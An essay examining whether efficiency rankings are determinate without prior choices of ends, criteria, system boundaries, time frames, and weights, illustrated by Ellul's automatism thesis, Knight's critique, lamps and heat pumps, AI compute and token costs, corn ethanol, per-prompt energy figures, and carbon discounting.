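# Whether "the most efficient method" is determinate without a prior choice of ends

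## The claim that the most efficient method chooses itself

Efficiency is how much of a wanted result a method produces relative to what it uses up. A boiler is more efficient if it turns more of its fuel into useful heat, and people apply the same idea to factories, hospitals, farms and offices. The term sounds neutral because people who disagree about politics or the good life can apparently still agree on which of two methods wastes less. Philosophers and sociologists of technology have long argued over whether it is neutral. Some hold that the most efficient method is a fact that measurement can establish. Others reply that there is no such fact until somebody has decided what the method is for and which burdens to count, whose, and over how long, so a choice that looks technical also depends on value judgments.

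The boldest case for treating the most efficient method as a plain fact comes from Jacques Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1964), first published in French in 1954 as *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*. Ellul, who taught law at Bordeaux and wrote sociology and theology, believed that modern societies had lost control of their own methods. He explained this partly by claiming that efficient methods impose themselves. If that claim is wrong, people in those societies are making choices without noticing, and could choose differently.

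### Three, four and the surgeon

Ellul used "technique" to mean all methods, in every field, that are arrived at rationally and aim at efficiency. The term covers propaganda, vocational guidance and the training of athletes as well as machines such as the lathe. *Jacques Ellul and the Technological Society in the 21st Century* (Jerónimo, Garcia and Mitcham, 2013) lists seven characteristics that he found in modern technique, including rationality, self-augmentation and autonomy. This section concerns another of them, the automatism of technical choice, which is the thesis that people adopt the most efficient method without anyone really choosing it.

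Ellul's account of automatism begins from the phrase "the one best way", a legacy of scientific management. Its founder, Taylor (1919), held in *The Principles of Scientific Management* that every element of every trade has one method "quicker and better than any of the rest". Ellul argued that once people have measured and calculated everything, and found one method more efficient than all those in use or in competition with it, its superiority is a matter of magnitude. Nobody can then choose between technical methods, just as nobody can choose whether four is greater than three, whatever their temperament or politics. In his view, the person who seems to decide only records the effects of various techniques, which a machine could do as well.

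Ellul's other illustration is a surgical operation that used to be impossible and has become feasible. Such an operation, he thought, is not an object of choice; it simply is. This supports a different idea from the arithmetic. The comparison of 3 with 4 concerns the ranking of two methods, whereas the operation has no rival in the story at all, and the thought is that people will do whatever they have become able to do. Ellul made a law of this in a later book, *The Technological System*, which came out in French in 1977 and in English in 1980: "Anything that can be done must be done." He allowed for rare exceptions, such as the American decision to give up a supersonic passenger plane. But a society could use every method it discovers and never settle which is the most efficient, or rank its methods with great care and leave a good one on the shelf. Only the ranking bears on whether efficiency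 has one answer. (What drives people to adopt the winner is a further matter, and competition is the usual explanation.)

The arithmetic is compelling because both numbers lie on one scale. But one method may take fewer hours and burn more fuel, or be fast and noisy, so someone must decide what goes into the score before either method can have one. The calculation then does determine which method comes first, ties aside, but only under the chosen measure. Ellul needed the same method to come first under every measure, which does not follow.

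### "From another point of view"

Ellul anticipated the objection that people sometimes abandon a method that has proved excellent, and so appear to be choosing. He argued that they have only analysed the results more thoroughly and found the method less efficient "from another point of view". In one of his two examples, industry concentrated production in large plants as far as it could, then tried to disperse it again. In the other, some producers gave up systems of very high output for steadier ones, though output per head might fall. He maintained that both changes were only improvements of the method.

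This concedes most of the point. There is no other point of view from which 3 is greater than 4.

The new system's output is steadier than the old one's but lower per head. The owners may have wanted profit all along and found that gluts and stoppages cancelled out the gains from their record months. In that case "improvement" is a fair word, but what the owners learned was how better to serve an end they already had. Or they may have come to want something else, such as a quieter workforce, in which case the new system is an improvement by the new standard and a step backwards by the old one. Ellul did not say which of these he had in mind, but on either reading the method is better only by a standard that somebody holds.

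*The Technological System* gives a similar case. France alone adopted 819-line television in 1947, and had to abandon it for the common 625-line standard when colour arrived. Ellul called this another fine example of automatism. But more lines give a finer picture. The advantage of the 625-line standard was that other countries used it, which is an excellent reason to switch, but it judges the standards by compatibility rather than picture quality.

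By the time of that book Ellul had softened the thesis. He now granted that there is at first a choice among several technical possibilities, but held that automatism sifts the choices afterwards, as experience shows which meet the technical requirements. His main evidence was nuclear power. The United States chose reactors that run on enriched uranium. France and Britain chose natural uranium because they wanted plutonium for a bomb, and France also wanted independence from the Americans. After spending enormous sums over some fifteen years, the French government switched to enriched uranium in 1969. Ellul took this to show that enriched uranium was "the only usable formula". He concluded that people who consider only technical reasons, and keep politics out, will generally make the best choice.

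The episode supports Ellul in showing that a government cannot make a reactor economical just by wanting it to be. But his verdict assumes that the end is electricity. If the end is a bomb, or freedom from a foreign supplier, natural uranium looks much less like a mistake. He reached his ranking by classing those ends as political and setting them aside. "The only usable formula" was too strong even for electricity, since Canada built a fleet of commercial power reactors that used natural uranium and heavy water.

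Automatism survives only as a claim about people. Perhaps the members of a technical society no longer ask what else they might measure. In *The Technological System* Ellul wrote that nobody picks a technical objective for its interest or for human needs, and that each specialist instead fixes it within his own speciality, at the line between what is possible and what is not yet possible. He added that technology as a whole has no end and "develops because it develops". A method has to be efficient at something, but each comparison can have a local aim even if technology as a whole has none. By Ellul's own account, specialists set those local aims.

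In the last chapter of the earlier book, Ellul wrote that the aims of technology were clear enough a century and a half ago but have since been obscured by the sheer size of the means. Optimistic technicians hope to recover them through a technical inquiry into ends, which would establish human needs numerically. Ellul was appalled that this would exclude whatever in human life can't be treated mathematically, because it cannot be an end for technique. A rule that admits only measurable ends already makes a drastic selection among ends. Ellul is describing a choice so habitual that nobody notices it any more, which is close to what his critics say and far from his comparison of choosing a method to seeing that 4 is greater than 3.

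### What a comparison has to fix

Son (2013), in *Are we still pursuing efficiency?*, notes that Ellul repeatedly insisted on the importance of efficiency but never explained the concept in detail. In an invented example that helps to explain it, a workshop needs 1,000 identical parts and has three ways of making them.

| Method | Labour (hours) | Energy (kWh) | Cost at $30 an hour and $0.20 per kWh |
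|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 | $500 |
| B | 20 | 100 | $620 |
| C | 22 | 1,100 | $880 |

To rank these methods the workshop needs a specification, meaning everything that it must fix before a ranking is possible:

- The end is what the method is for, the result wanted for its own sake in the choice at hand. Here it is 1,000 usable parts.
- The criteria are the quantities that make a method better or worse. The table has hours and kilowatt-hours; scrap, noise and injuries could join them.
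- The system boundary is the line that decides which inputs, outputs and side effects enter the comparison. This one runs along the workshop wall, so that smoke from the power station falls outside it.
- The time frame is the period that the comparison covers. A single batch leaves out the slow wear on the machines.
- The weights are the rates at which unlike quantities are exchanged to give a single score. In the last column prices do this work, and they make an hour of labour worth 150 kWh.

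With all of that in place, $500 is certainly less than $620. Jerónimo and colleagues remark that knowledge of inputs and outputs becomes precise once people have specified them, and that this gives technical knowledge an "illusion of certainty". "Illusion" is slightly too strong, because the certainty is real, although it covers only what comes after the specification.

A question is determinate if it has one answer. A method is determinately the most efficient if it is more efficient than every rival under every admissible specification. Method A comes first if the workshop counts only hours, or if it uses the prices in the table. Method B comes first if the workshop counts only energy. If all three specifications are admissible, no method is determinately the most efficient. Method C still cannot come first as long as hours and energy are the only criteria and less of each is better, because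 it needs more of both than either A or B.

A specification is admissible if it gets the facts right and reasonably spells out what the people concerned want. Counting only energy would be odd in a workshop that hires by the hour, but sensible in one where salaried staff have time to spare and the state rations electricity. Someone could cheat by admitting only one specification, which makes any ranking determinate by decree, or by admitting every specification, including one that rewards waste, which ensures that no ranking is ever determinate. So anyone who calls a method the most efficient without qualification should give a reason for each specification they leave out. Ellul left out the bomb and French independence on the grounds that they were political, but that doesn't show why a comparison of reactors should ignore them.

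### Three claims that are easy to run together

The usual objection to Ellul is that efficiency is relative to an end. This is hard to deny, and his allies do not deny it. In a foreword to the English edition, quoted in *Coming to Grips with Ellul* (2006), the sociologist Robert K. Merton defined technique as standardized means "for attaining a predetermined result". Ellul could agree and lose little, since he could still claim that the method chooses itself once someone has named the result and engineers have done the calculations.

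A stronger objection to the claim is that naming the end can still leave the measure, the boundary, the time frame and the weights open. It does in the workshop, where all three methods yield the same 1,000 parts, but wanting 1,000 parts doesn't determine how many kilowatt-hours an hour of somebody's work is worth. Whether this holds generally has to be checked case by case. An end may be detailed enough to settle these choices, or one method may be so good that they make no difference.

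The open choices do not necessarily hide values, although critics often add that they do. A team might choose its time frame out of habit, and the choice might leave nobody better or worse off. Or it might print its weights on the first page, where anyone can see the values behind them. To show that values are hidden, a critic has to identify people who gain or lose from how the comparison was set up, and show that a reader of the final figure could not have known this.

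None of the three claims makes efficiency arbitrary. Which hospital is nearest depends on where the ambulance is, but no one infers that the driver may go to whichever hospital he likes. At the prices in the table, A is cheaper than B, and a manager who says otherwise has added wrongly. A manager can also get the specification wrong. He might enter two cents for a kilowatt-hour that costs him 20, which is a mistake about a fact, or leave out wages when wages are what he is trying to save, which is a mistake about his own end.

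## What counts as useful output

All three methods in the workshop made the same 1,000 parts, so nobody had to ask what counted as output. The American economist Frank Knight thought this question came before any other. His 1923 essay "The Ethics of Competition" (published in Spanish as *La ética de la competencia*, 2002) starts from the conservation of matter and energy. Whatever goes into a machine comes out again in some form. If efficiency were the ratio of all output to input, every machine would be 100 per cent efficient. Machines differ in efficiency only because engineers count just the useful output, and calling output useful is a judgment of value. Knight concluded that there is no purely mechanical efficiency, even in physics and engineering.

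If Knight is right, a machine has no efficiency to measure until a purpose determines which part of what it does counts as useful output. This objection is more fundamental than the usual one, that efficiency is relative to an end. Ellul could accept the usual objection and still treat efficiency as a physical quantity that people put to various purposes.

Knight was attacking the economist Thorstein Veblen, who wanted society to take industry away from financiers and hand it to technicians. Knight replied that the military experts would spend everything on the army and navy, while the doctors could use all of it and more on health. He wrote that "mechanical or technical efficiency is a meaningless combination of words", which the economist Donald Boudreaux still quotes with approval on his blog. Ellul's specialists, who each set an objective within their own speciality, would face the same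 problem as soon as two of them wanted the same steel.

Paul Heyne, an economist at the University of Washington, restated the argument in an entry for the online library Econlib. An engineer who prefers the machine that does more work per unit of energy is, he wrote, "implicitly counting only the useful work done". Heyne went on to ask whose valuations should count and how to weigh them against each other. (Economists usually answer with money, which has problems of its own.)

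### A lamp that is also a heater

Suppose that a filament lamp draws 60 watts of electricity and gives off 3 watts of visible light and 57 watts of heat, while an LED lamp gives off the same amount of light but draws only 9 watts. As light sources, the filament lamp is 5 per cent efficient and the LED lamp is 33 per cent efficient. As heaters for a closed room, both are 100 per cent efficient, because the walls and furniture also absorb the light and grow warmer. The efficiencies change when heat is counted as the useful output instead of light, although neither lamp has physically changed.

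In a room that an electric heater keeps at a steady temperature, replacing the filament lamp with the LED cuts the power used for lighting by 51 watts, but the heater then has to supply 51 watts more, so total consumption stays the same. In July, when the heater is off, the full 51 watts is saved. A farmer who rears chicks under the lamp has good reason to prefer the filament, because most of its heat leaves as infrared radiation and warms the birds below, whereas an LED sheds most of its heat from its base.

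Heyne went too far when he claimed that every process is perfectly efficient from a strictly physical standpoint. Energy is conserved, but a process can destroy some of its capacity to do work. For example, a motor can run on 60 watts of electricity but not on 60 watts of lukewarm air. Given the temperature of the surroundings, engineers can calculate this loss without knowing what anyone wants. But this measure can't replace a purpose, because a lamp destroys the least capacity for work when it is off, and someone has to want light to prefer it on.

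A 100 per cent efficient electric heater delivers one unit of heat for each unit of electricity, but a heat pump can deliver three because it draws the rest from the air outside. Whether that outside heat counts as an input depends on where we draw the system boundary.

### What the device is for

An engineer would answer that the device's function, or the specification the client signed, determines which output is useful, and that the engineer measures that output. On this view, a lamp is for lighting, so anyone who rates it as a heater is answering a different question.

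Engineering definitions of efficiency tend to assume the machine's function. The historian Jennifer Alexander (2009) quotes three from a dictionary of mechanical engineering. One is the ratio of energy output to energy input, which, taken literally, would make every machine 100 per cent efficient. Another compares a machine's performance with its theoretical performance, which depends on what the machine is supposed to do. The third divides mechanical advantage by velocity ratio, which suits lifting gear. If a worker raises a load with a third of the force needed to lift it directly, the mechanical advantage is 3. If he pulls in four metres of rope for each metre the load rises, the velocity ratio is 4, and the hoist is 75 per cent efficient. This calculation assumes a purpose, because the "load" is the thing somebody wants lifted.

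The engineer's answer settles a good deal, because once the hoist's function is fixed, its efficiency of 75 per cent is a fact that two engineers will both find even if they disagree about everything else. Knight himself granted that in simple cases, such as the electric motor, the line between useful motion and useless heat is too clear to argue about. There may be only one admissible specification in such cases. If so, Ellul gets the result he wanted, and "meaningless" was the wrong word for the phrase, since everybody completes it in the same way.

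The person measuring efficiency does not have to share the purpose. *Efficiency and the Social Ideal* (Emmett, 2011), an address in a collection on Knight's years in Iowa, points out that people can work as efficiently for a bad end as for a good one. A pacifist can measure the efficiency of a munitions factory if she knows what its owners want from it. She is then reporting their value judgment without making it herself.

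But someone has to specify what a device's function is. Some northern American towns replaced the bulbs in their traffic signals with LEDs, which use far less electricity, and then found in winter that snow stuck to the lenses. The heat from the old bulbs had melted it. Before the change, people would have said that a traffic signal's function is to show drivers a coloured light, and would have counted the heat as waste. The heat served that function by keeping the lenses clear, but nobody had needed to mention it because the old bulbs always produced it.

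Efficiency is harder to compare when a device has two useful outputs. A steam engine, which Knight also mentions, is one example. If its owner releases the exhaust steam, only the motion counts, but if he pipes the steam into the radiators, the heat counts too. Suppose one engine turns 20 per cent of its fuel's energy into motion, while another turns 15 per cent into motion and also heats the building. An owner who uses the heat can't rank them without deciding how much motion a given amount of heat is worth. If he specifies this in a contract, the engineer can truthfully say that he made no value judgment, because the owner had already made it.

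### Counting computation

Even when people agree on a purpose, they can disagree about what to measure. An image classifier has the narrow job of naming what is in a picture, and its users can agree on how to mark its answers. Measuring the resources it uses is less straightforward. Engineers count its parameters, the numbers it learns in training and has to hold in memory. They also count the arithmetic operations it performs on each image and time how long it takes.

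*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) complains that researchers often report one of these figures and assume the others follow. It gives the example of the Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The versions below differ only in patch size.

| Patch width (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Time per image (milliseconds) |
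|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

Of the four versions, the one with the smallest patches is the most efficient by parameter count but the least efficient by number of operations. It uses about 84 times as many operations as the version with the largest patches and takes about 65 times as long, because it processes a sequence of 785 items rather than 17. It has fewer parameters because the layer that reads in each patch grows with patch size, from about 0.15 million parameters for the smallest patches to 9.4 million for the largest.

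These timings come from one kind of Google chip, and the comparison leaves out accuracy, so the faster version may be less accurate. Another comparison by Dehghani and colleagues includes accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, a family of networks called EfficientNets had the best accuracy for a given number of parameters or operations. Swin Transformers, a rival family, had the best accuracy for a given speed on an Nvidia processor. The EfficientNets' designers had searched for networks with few operations, so the family's lead on that measure is expected. The measures mostly agreed within a single family, but they could rank different designs differently.

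Two years later Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Framework Tax*, tested whether networks that perform fewer operations run faster. They ran language and image networks on seven Nvidia processors, using three software frameworks. With small batches of input, the running time hardly depended on the number of operations, because the framework needed a fixed time to send each step to the processor. Making a language network wider added operations without slowing it down, and the Funnel Transformer was slower than the older BERT despite performing fewer operations. With large batches, arithmetic took up most of the time, so fewer operations did help. The software and chips have since aged, so the batch sizes at which the number of operations starts to matter will have changed.

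Some of this disagreement is factual. Someone who wants quick answers but counts operations is using a poor measure, and can fix that by timing the network instead. Timing won't help someone choose between a network that fits on a cheap phone and one that answers sooner. Dehghani and colleagues add that training cost matters a great deal for a recommendation system, because it needs constant retraining, while a device that has to respond at once needs speed.

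### Tokens, tasks and right answers

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. Reasoning models generate hidden tokens before they answer, and customers pay for those too, so a model with a lower price per token can cost more per answer. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that these hidden tokens account for 94.7 per cent of the spending on generated tokens in the median run with reasoning switched on.

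Suppose model P charges $2 per million tokens and uses 30,000 of them on a task, while model Q charges $5 per million and uses 6,000. P is cheaper per token, but a task costs 6 cents with P and 3 cents with Q. If P gets 95 per cent of the tasks right and Q only 40 per cent, P is cheaper per right answer, at about 6.3 cents against 7.5 cents for Q, assuming that the buyer can spot wrong answers at no cost and that each new attempt has the same chance of success.

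The first of these reversals is common in practice. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that actual costs reversed the order of the listed token prices in roughly a third of 336 comparisons. They ran each model at a single reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality, so their figure doesn't cover the second reversal. *The Price of Thinking* estimates the cost of a correct answer, but for only one model. Setting that model to high effort added about one cent to the average call and also raised the estimated cost per correct answer, though that estimate has no confidence interval.

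It is harder to find out whether completed work has become cheaper. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds price indices from posted prices and adjusts them for model quality, using a capability scale drawn from 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval, 10 to 59 per cent). An index that followed the prices of the same models from month to month fell by only 7 per cent a year, because most of the improvement came from new models at old prices.

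The first version of the paper also reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling, but Zhu has since withdrawn that result. The revised version multiplies each model's price by the tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, and calculates the trend in three ways. Two show a rise and one a fall, and every interval includes zero. The results are inconclusive mainly because the token counts date from the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. A buyer therefore can't tell from these data whether the same work costs more or less than it did.

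The price per token has weaknesses as well. Zhu had only list prices, which miss discounts, and could not weight the models by how much customers spend on them. The estimated annual fall ranges from about 29 to 59 per cent, depending on how the capability scale is treated. Still, per-token prices are much easier to collect than the cost of finished work, so it is tempting to use them for both.

### Code written and software used

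A finished task may be only a step towards something else. Programmers record their changes in small bundles called commits, and occasionally package the program as a release for others to use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who had started using AI tools, and matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

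Developers who had adopted every kind of coding tool from autocomplete to autonomous agents made 180 per cent more commits, worked on 50 per cent more projects and put out 30 per cent more releases. They wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before. The tools therefore made them about 17 times as productive if output means lines of code, or 1.3 times if it means releases.

This is an observational study, and people who take up a new tool may be about to get busier anyway. The matching, the similar trends before adoption and the placebo tests with non-AI tools make that explanation less likely but don't rule it out. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the continued need for people to review code and manage releases.

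They also looked at four marketplaces for applications, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new applications rose in most of them, but total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any. These figures cover whole marketplaces rather than the developers in the main study, so they cannot show what happened to any particular developer's extra releases. They also do not show whether the new applications are poor or are good but slow to find users.

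These figures measure only output, and a firm deciding whether to buy the tools also needs to know what they cost. If the tools raised the cost of employing a developer by half (an invented figure), the firm would get about 87 per cent more commits for each dollar, but about 13 per cent fewer releases. Whether it should buy them therefore depends on which of the two it counts as output.

Releases seem to be a better measure of useful output than commits, which hardly anyone wants for their own sake. But the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use. A team that maintains a hospital's records software may mainly want a year without a breakdown, and a tool that helped with that might not change the number of commits, releases or downloads.

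## System boundaries, time frames and uncounted costs

People who agree on a method's purpose and on what counts as its output can still disagree about which inputs to count. For a household that wants warm rooms, a heat pump may be more efficient than a gas boiler if only the energy measured at the household's meters is counted, but less efficient if the fuel burned at the power station is counted instead.

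Suppose the pump delivers 2.2 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while the boiler turns 90 per cent of its gas into heat. Measured at the meters, the pump is far more efficient, at 220 per cent. But if the electricity comes from a gas-fired station that converts 40 per cent of its fuel, each unit of gas becomes 0.4 units of electricity and then 0.88 units of heat, so the pump's efficiency is 88 per cent, slightly below the boiler's. A better pump, delivering 3 units of heat, is 300 per cent efficient at the meter and 120 per cent efficient when measured from the station's fuel, so it is more efficient than the boiler on both measures. With this power station, the same is true of any pump that delivers more than 2.25 units of heat per unit of electricity.

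A pump's efficiency score depends as much on the power station as on the pump itself. If wind supplies half the electricity and we count only the fuel burned, the weaker pump scores 176 per cent. In *Do we measure energy efficiency logically?*, the energy consultant Garforth observes that counting energy at its source works well while a grid runs mainly on coal, gas or uranium, but becomes less useful as renewable power grows.

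Patterson (1996), in *What is energy efficiency?*, listed where to draw the system boundary among the persistent problems of measuring energy efficiency, along with value judgments and the difficulty of dividing energy between joint products. The boundary also affects figures for whole countries. Switzerland uses little energy per unit of national income, but Velasco-Fernández, Dunlop and Giampietro (2019), in *Fallacies of energy efficiency indicators*, point out that it earns much of that income from finance and imports most of its industrial goods. The fuel that foreign factories burn to make those goods counts towards other countries' energy use.

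### The boiler and the jumper

The sociologist Elizabeth Shove applies the same idea to the home. In *What is wrong with energy efficiency?* (2018), she recounts that British boilers have become much more efficient, but average indoor temperatures in winter have also risen by about 4°C since 1970, partly because people now heat the whole house instead of one or two rooms.

Suppose it is 6°C outside and a household raises its indoor temperature from 14°C to 18°C, with the same walls and windows. The gap between indoors and outdoors grows from 8 degrees to 12, so the house needs 50 per cent more heat. At 14°C, an old boiler that was 70 per cent efficient burned 143 units of gas to supply 100 units of heat. At 18°C, a new boiler that is 90 per cent efficient burns 167 units to supply 150, so the household uses more gas even though its boiler is more efficient.

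Shove also asks why the calculation should be about rooms. If the aim is to keep people warm, a thick jumper does it for almost no fuel, but standard assessments treat clothing as a matter of taste and assume a fixed amount of it. She is right that a comparison of boilers leaves this option out. She concludes that efficiency policies are counter-productive because they entrench present standards of comfort and make them look like needs. Her argument is conceptual, and she does not estimate how much energy people would have used without those policies.

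### Corn ethanol

In 2005 David Pimentel and Tad Patzek calculated that producing ethanol from American corn took 29 per cent more fossil energy than the ethanol contained. The following year, Farrell and colleagues (2006) reviewed six studies in *Ethanol Can Contribute to Energy and Environmental Goals*, published in *Science*, and found a net energy gain. Grist's *Ethanol decent on efficiency but not on greenhouse gases, study finds* put that gain at about 20 per cent. By these figures, producing ethanol that contains 100 units of energy takes 129 units of fossil energy according to Pimentel and Patzek, and about 83 according to Farrell's group.

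Farrell and colleagues blamed the negative results on some obsolete data and on the neglect of co-products. A distillery also produces animal feed and corn oil. Without them, other producers would have to spend energy making substitutes, so Farrell's group subtracted that energy from the total attributed to ethanol. Salon (2006) first reported that co-products explained the change from a negative to a positive result, then printed a correction after Farrell said that they were not the only cause. Unlike replacing old data, which corrects a factual error, crediting the feed widens the system boundary to include farms that have no connection to the distillery.

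Pimentel replied that Farrell's group had overvalued the by-products and left out farm machinery. Tractors are made of steel, steel is made from ore, and mining ore takes equipment that also has to be made. The inputs usually get smaller at each step back, so an analyst can stop once the remainder is too small to change the answer. But here 17 missing units would wipe out the gain.

Cleveland, Hall and Herendeen (2006), in *Energy Returns on Ethanol Production*, a letter to *Science*, called the break-even test a red herring and thought it more important to compare ethanol with other energy sources. By their estimate, oil producers got about 15 units of energy for each unit they used, against 1.2 to 1.6 for corn ethanol. They also accused Farrell's group of comparing ethanol's energy return with the efficiency of an oil refinery, which is a different quantity. A refinery cannot deliver more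 energy than its crude oil contains, so petrol's ratio of energy output to input is always below 1 if the crude counts as an input.

Oil therefore wins by a wide margin if the crude in the ground is free, and ethanol wins if it is not. A country worried about how fast it is using up its fossil fuels should count the crude. If it wants to know how much of its energy it must plough back into getting more, it should count only what producers spend. (Nobody in this dispute counted the sunlight that fell on the corn.)

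In another letter, Hagens, Costanza and Mulder showed that a small positive return may add little net energy. At 1.2 to 1, five of every six units produced replace the energy spent, so an acre that yields 360 gallons of ethanol adds only 60 net gallons. At 1.6 to 1, the top of the range that Cleveland and colleagues gave, it would add 135.

Part of the disagreement could be resolved without choosing a system boundary. For ethanol made from woody plants instead of corn, Pimentel and Patzek found a return of 0.69 units of energy per unit invested, while another estimate ranged from 4.4 to 6.6. According to a third letter in the same exchange, the main reason was that Pimentel and Patzek assumed a distillery that buys its heat, whereas other analysts assumed one that burns the plants' lignin. Both results could be right, since they describe different distilleries.

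The disagreement over net energy hardly matters to a government that only wants to import less oil. All six studies that Farrell and colleagues reviewed indicated that corn ethanol uses much less petroleum than petrol does, so all six rank ethanol above petrol for that purpose. Cleveland and colleagues objected that this aim is too narrow, because ethanol often depends on natural gas, which the United States was also importing.

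### One prompt, 0.10 or 0.24 watt-hours

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, by Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google (2025), puts the energy used by the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant in May 2025 at 0.10 watt-hours by a narrow method similar to earlier benchmarks, and at 0.24 watt-hours by a comprehensive one.

| Energy per prompt (watt-hours) | Narrow | Comprehensive |
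|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | not counted | 0.06 |
| Idle machines held in reserve | not counted | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overheads | not counted | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The figure for the chips alone differs between the two methods because the narrow one samples only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, to imitate a benchmark on busy machines. If both methods covered the whole fleet, widening the boundary would raise the figure from 0.14 to 0.24, or about 1.7 times. The rest of the difference comes from the choice of data centres.

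The wider boundary makes sense for anyone who wants to know what it takes to run the service. The chips can't work without the machines around them, and Google keeps spare machines ready so that users get prompt answers when traffic rises. But Elsworth and colleagues still leave out users' own devices and the external networks that carry the prompts, because Google does not control them. That is a sensible rule for a company looking for savings it can make, but someone who wants to know how much electricity chatbots use worldwide has no reason to leave out those devices and networks.

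They also exclude the energy used to train the models. This is correct for a person deciding whether to send one more prompt, because the training has already happened, but it leaves out a large part of the energy use when a company is deciding whether to build the next model. Dividing the training energy among prompts also requires a time frame. If training took 50 gigawatt-hours (an invented figure), it would add 0.5 watt-hours per prompt over the first 100 billion prompts, but only 0.05 over a trillion.

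Using a median also limits the figure. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a minority of very demanding prompts would pull up the mean, and they wanted a figure for ordinary use. But total consumption is the number of prompts multiplied by the mean, so nobody can work out Google's electricity use from the median of 0.24 watt-hours.

Elsworth and colleagues' carbon figure for the median prompt depends on an accounting convention. In 2024 the grids that supplied Google emitted an average of 345 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Google counted 94 grams after crediting itself with the clean energy it had bought. The electricity for the median prompt therefore accounts for about 0.08 grams by the first method and 0.02 by the second, which Elsworth and colleagues use. Their water figure, 0.26 millilitres, covers cooling at the data centres but excludes the water that power stations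 used.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours. He did not say what the figure included, and he gave an average where Google gives a median, so it does not show that Gemini is more efficient. Elsworth and colleagues rightly say that the two figures cannot be compared. Their own data come from Google's internal monitoring, which outsiders cannot repeat.

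They also report that the energy used by the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year. The comparison treats a prompt in May 2024 and one in May 2025 as the same service, although the questions and the quality of the answers may have changed. Shove raises a similar problem with official tallies of the energy efficiency has saved since 1990. Moving the starting date back to 1850 would give an absurd result, because people used energy for very different things then.

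### Damage outside the accounts

The workshop's costs, $500 for method A and $620 for method B, leave out the smoke from the power station. The smoke is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who have no part in the decision.

Suppose that generating each kilowatt-hour does $0.15 of damage to other people's health and property. Method A uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours and so does $150 of damage, while method B uses 100 and does $15. Adding the damage to the workshop's own costs gives $650 for A and $635 for B, so B becomes the cheaper method. B uses 900 fewer kilowatt-hours but costs the workshop $120 more, so it is cheaper overall whenever the damage exceeds about 13.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

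Both rankings are correct. A is cheaper for the workshop, and B is cheaper for the workshop and its neighbours taken together. An owner who reports only that A is "more efficient" has told the truth about his own costs, but a reader could easily take it for a statement about everyone's. If the government taxed electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the two rankings would agree, because the owner would then pay for the damage himself. (Whether the neighbours are entitled to compensation is a separate matter.)

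### How long to count

An analyst also has to decide how many years of effects to count. Methane warms the planet strongly but breaks down within decades, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. A tonne of methane causes roughly as much warming as 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years, or 80 tonnes over 20 years. Suppose one process emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while its rival emits 40 tonnes and leaks a tonne of methane. The rival does less harm over a century, at the equivalent of 70 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but more over 20 years, at 120. Kammen, Farrell and colleagues (2007) note in *Energy and Greenhouse Impacts of Biofuels* that most studies of fuels use the 100-year figures.

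Economists usually discount later costs, giving them less weight, rather than ignoring all costs after some date. At an annual rate *r*, damage worth *D* that occurs *t* years from now counts today as *D*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. Damage of $100 in a century counts as $8.46 at 2.5 per cent and $22.56 at 1.5 per cent. Lowering the rate by one percentage point therefore multiplies the weight of this damage by more than two and a half, though it would hardly change the weight of next year's costs.

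Much of the damage from carbon dioxide comes long after it is emitted, so the discount rate matters a great deal. The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the net harm from emitting one more tonne. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) estimates it at three discount rates, and Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the results. For a tonne emitted in 2020, they range from $120 to $340 in 2020 dollars. The table below applies these values to the workshop, assuming that its power station emits 0.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and does no other damage.

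| Discount rate | Social cost per tonne | Damage per kWh | Method A, total | Method B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $120 | $0.096 | $596 | $630 |
| 2.0% | $190 | $0.152 | $652 | $635 |
| 1.5% | $340 | $0.272 | $772 | $647 |

Method A is cheaper at 2.5 per cent, and B is cheaper at the other two rates. The machines and the climate are the same in every row.

One reason for discounting is that people in the future may be richer, so losing a dollar would hurt them less. This reason depends on a forecast of economic growth and a judgment about how much less a dollar matters to a rich person. Another reason is that people prefer to have good things sooner, which is harder to defend when some people wait and others benefit. An analyst can avoid taking a position by using the interest rate on government bonds, but that rate reflects what today's savers, who will not live through the damage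 of 2200, will accept for postponing their own spending.

Cost of Carbon urges officials to use the EPA's values for the social cost of carbon, but calls them underestimates because they omit many kinds of climate damage. The values lost most of their official standing in 2025. In January, President Trump disbanded the federal working group on the social cost of carbon and told the EPA to consider eliminating the calculation from federal permits and regulations. In May, his budget office told agencies to put a price on greenhouse-gas emissions only where the law plainly required it.

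### Would full knowledge settle the boundary?

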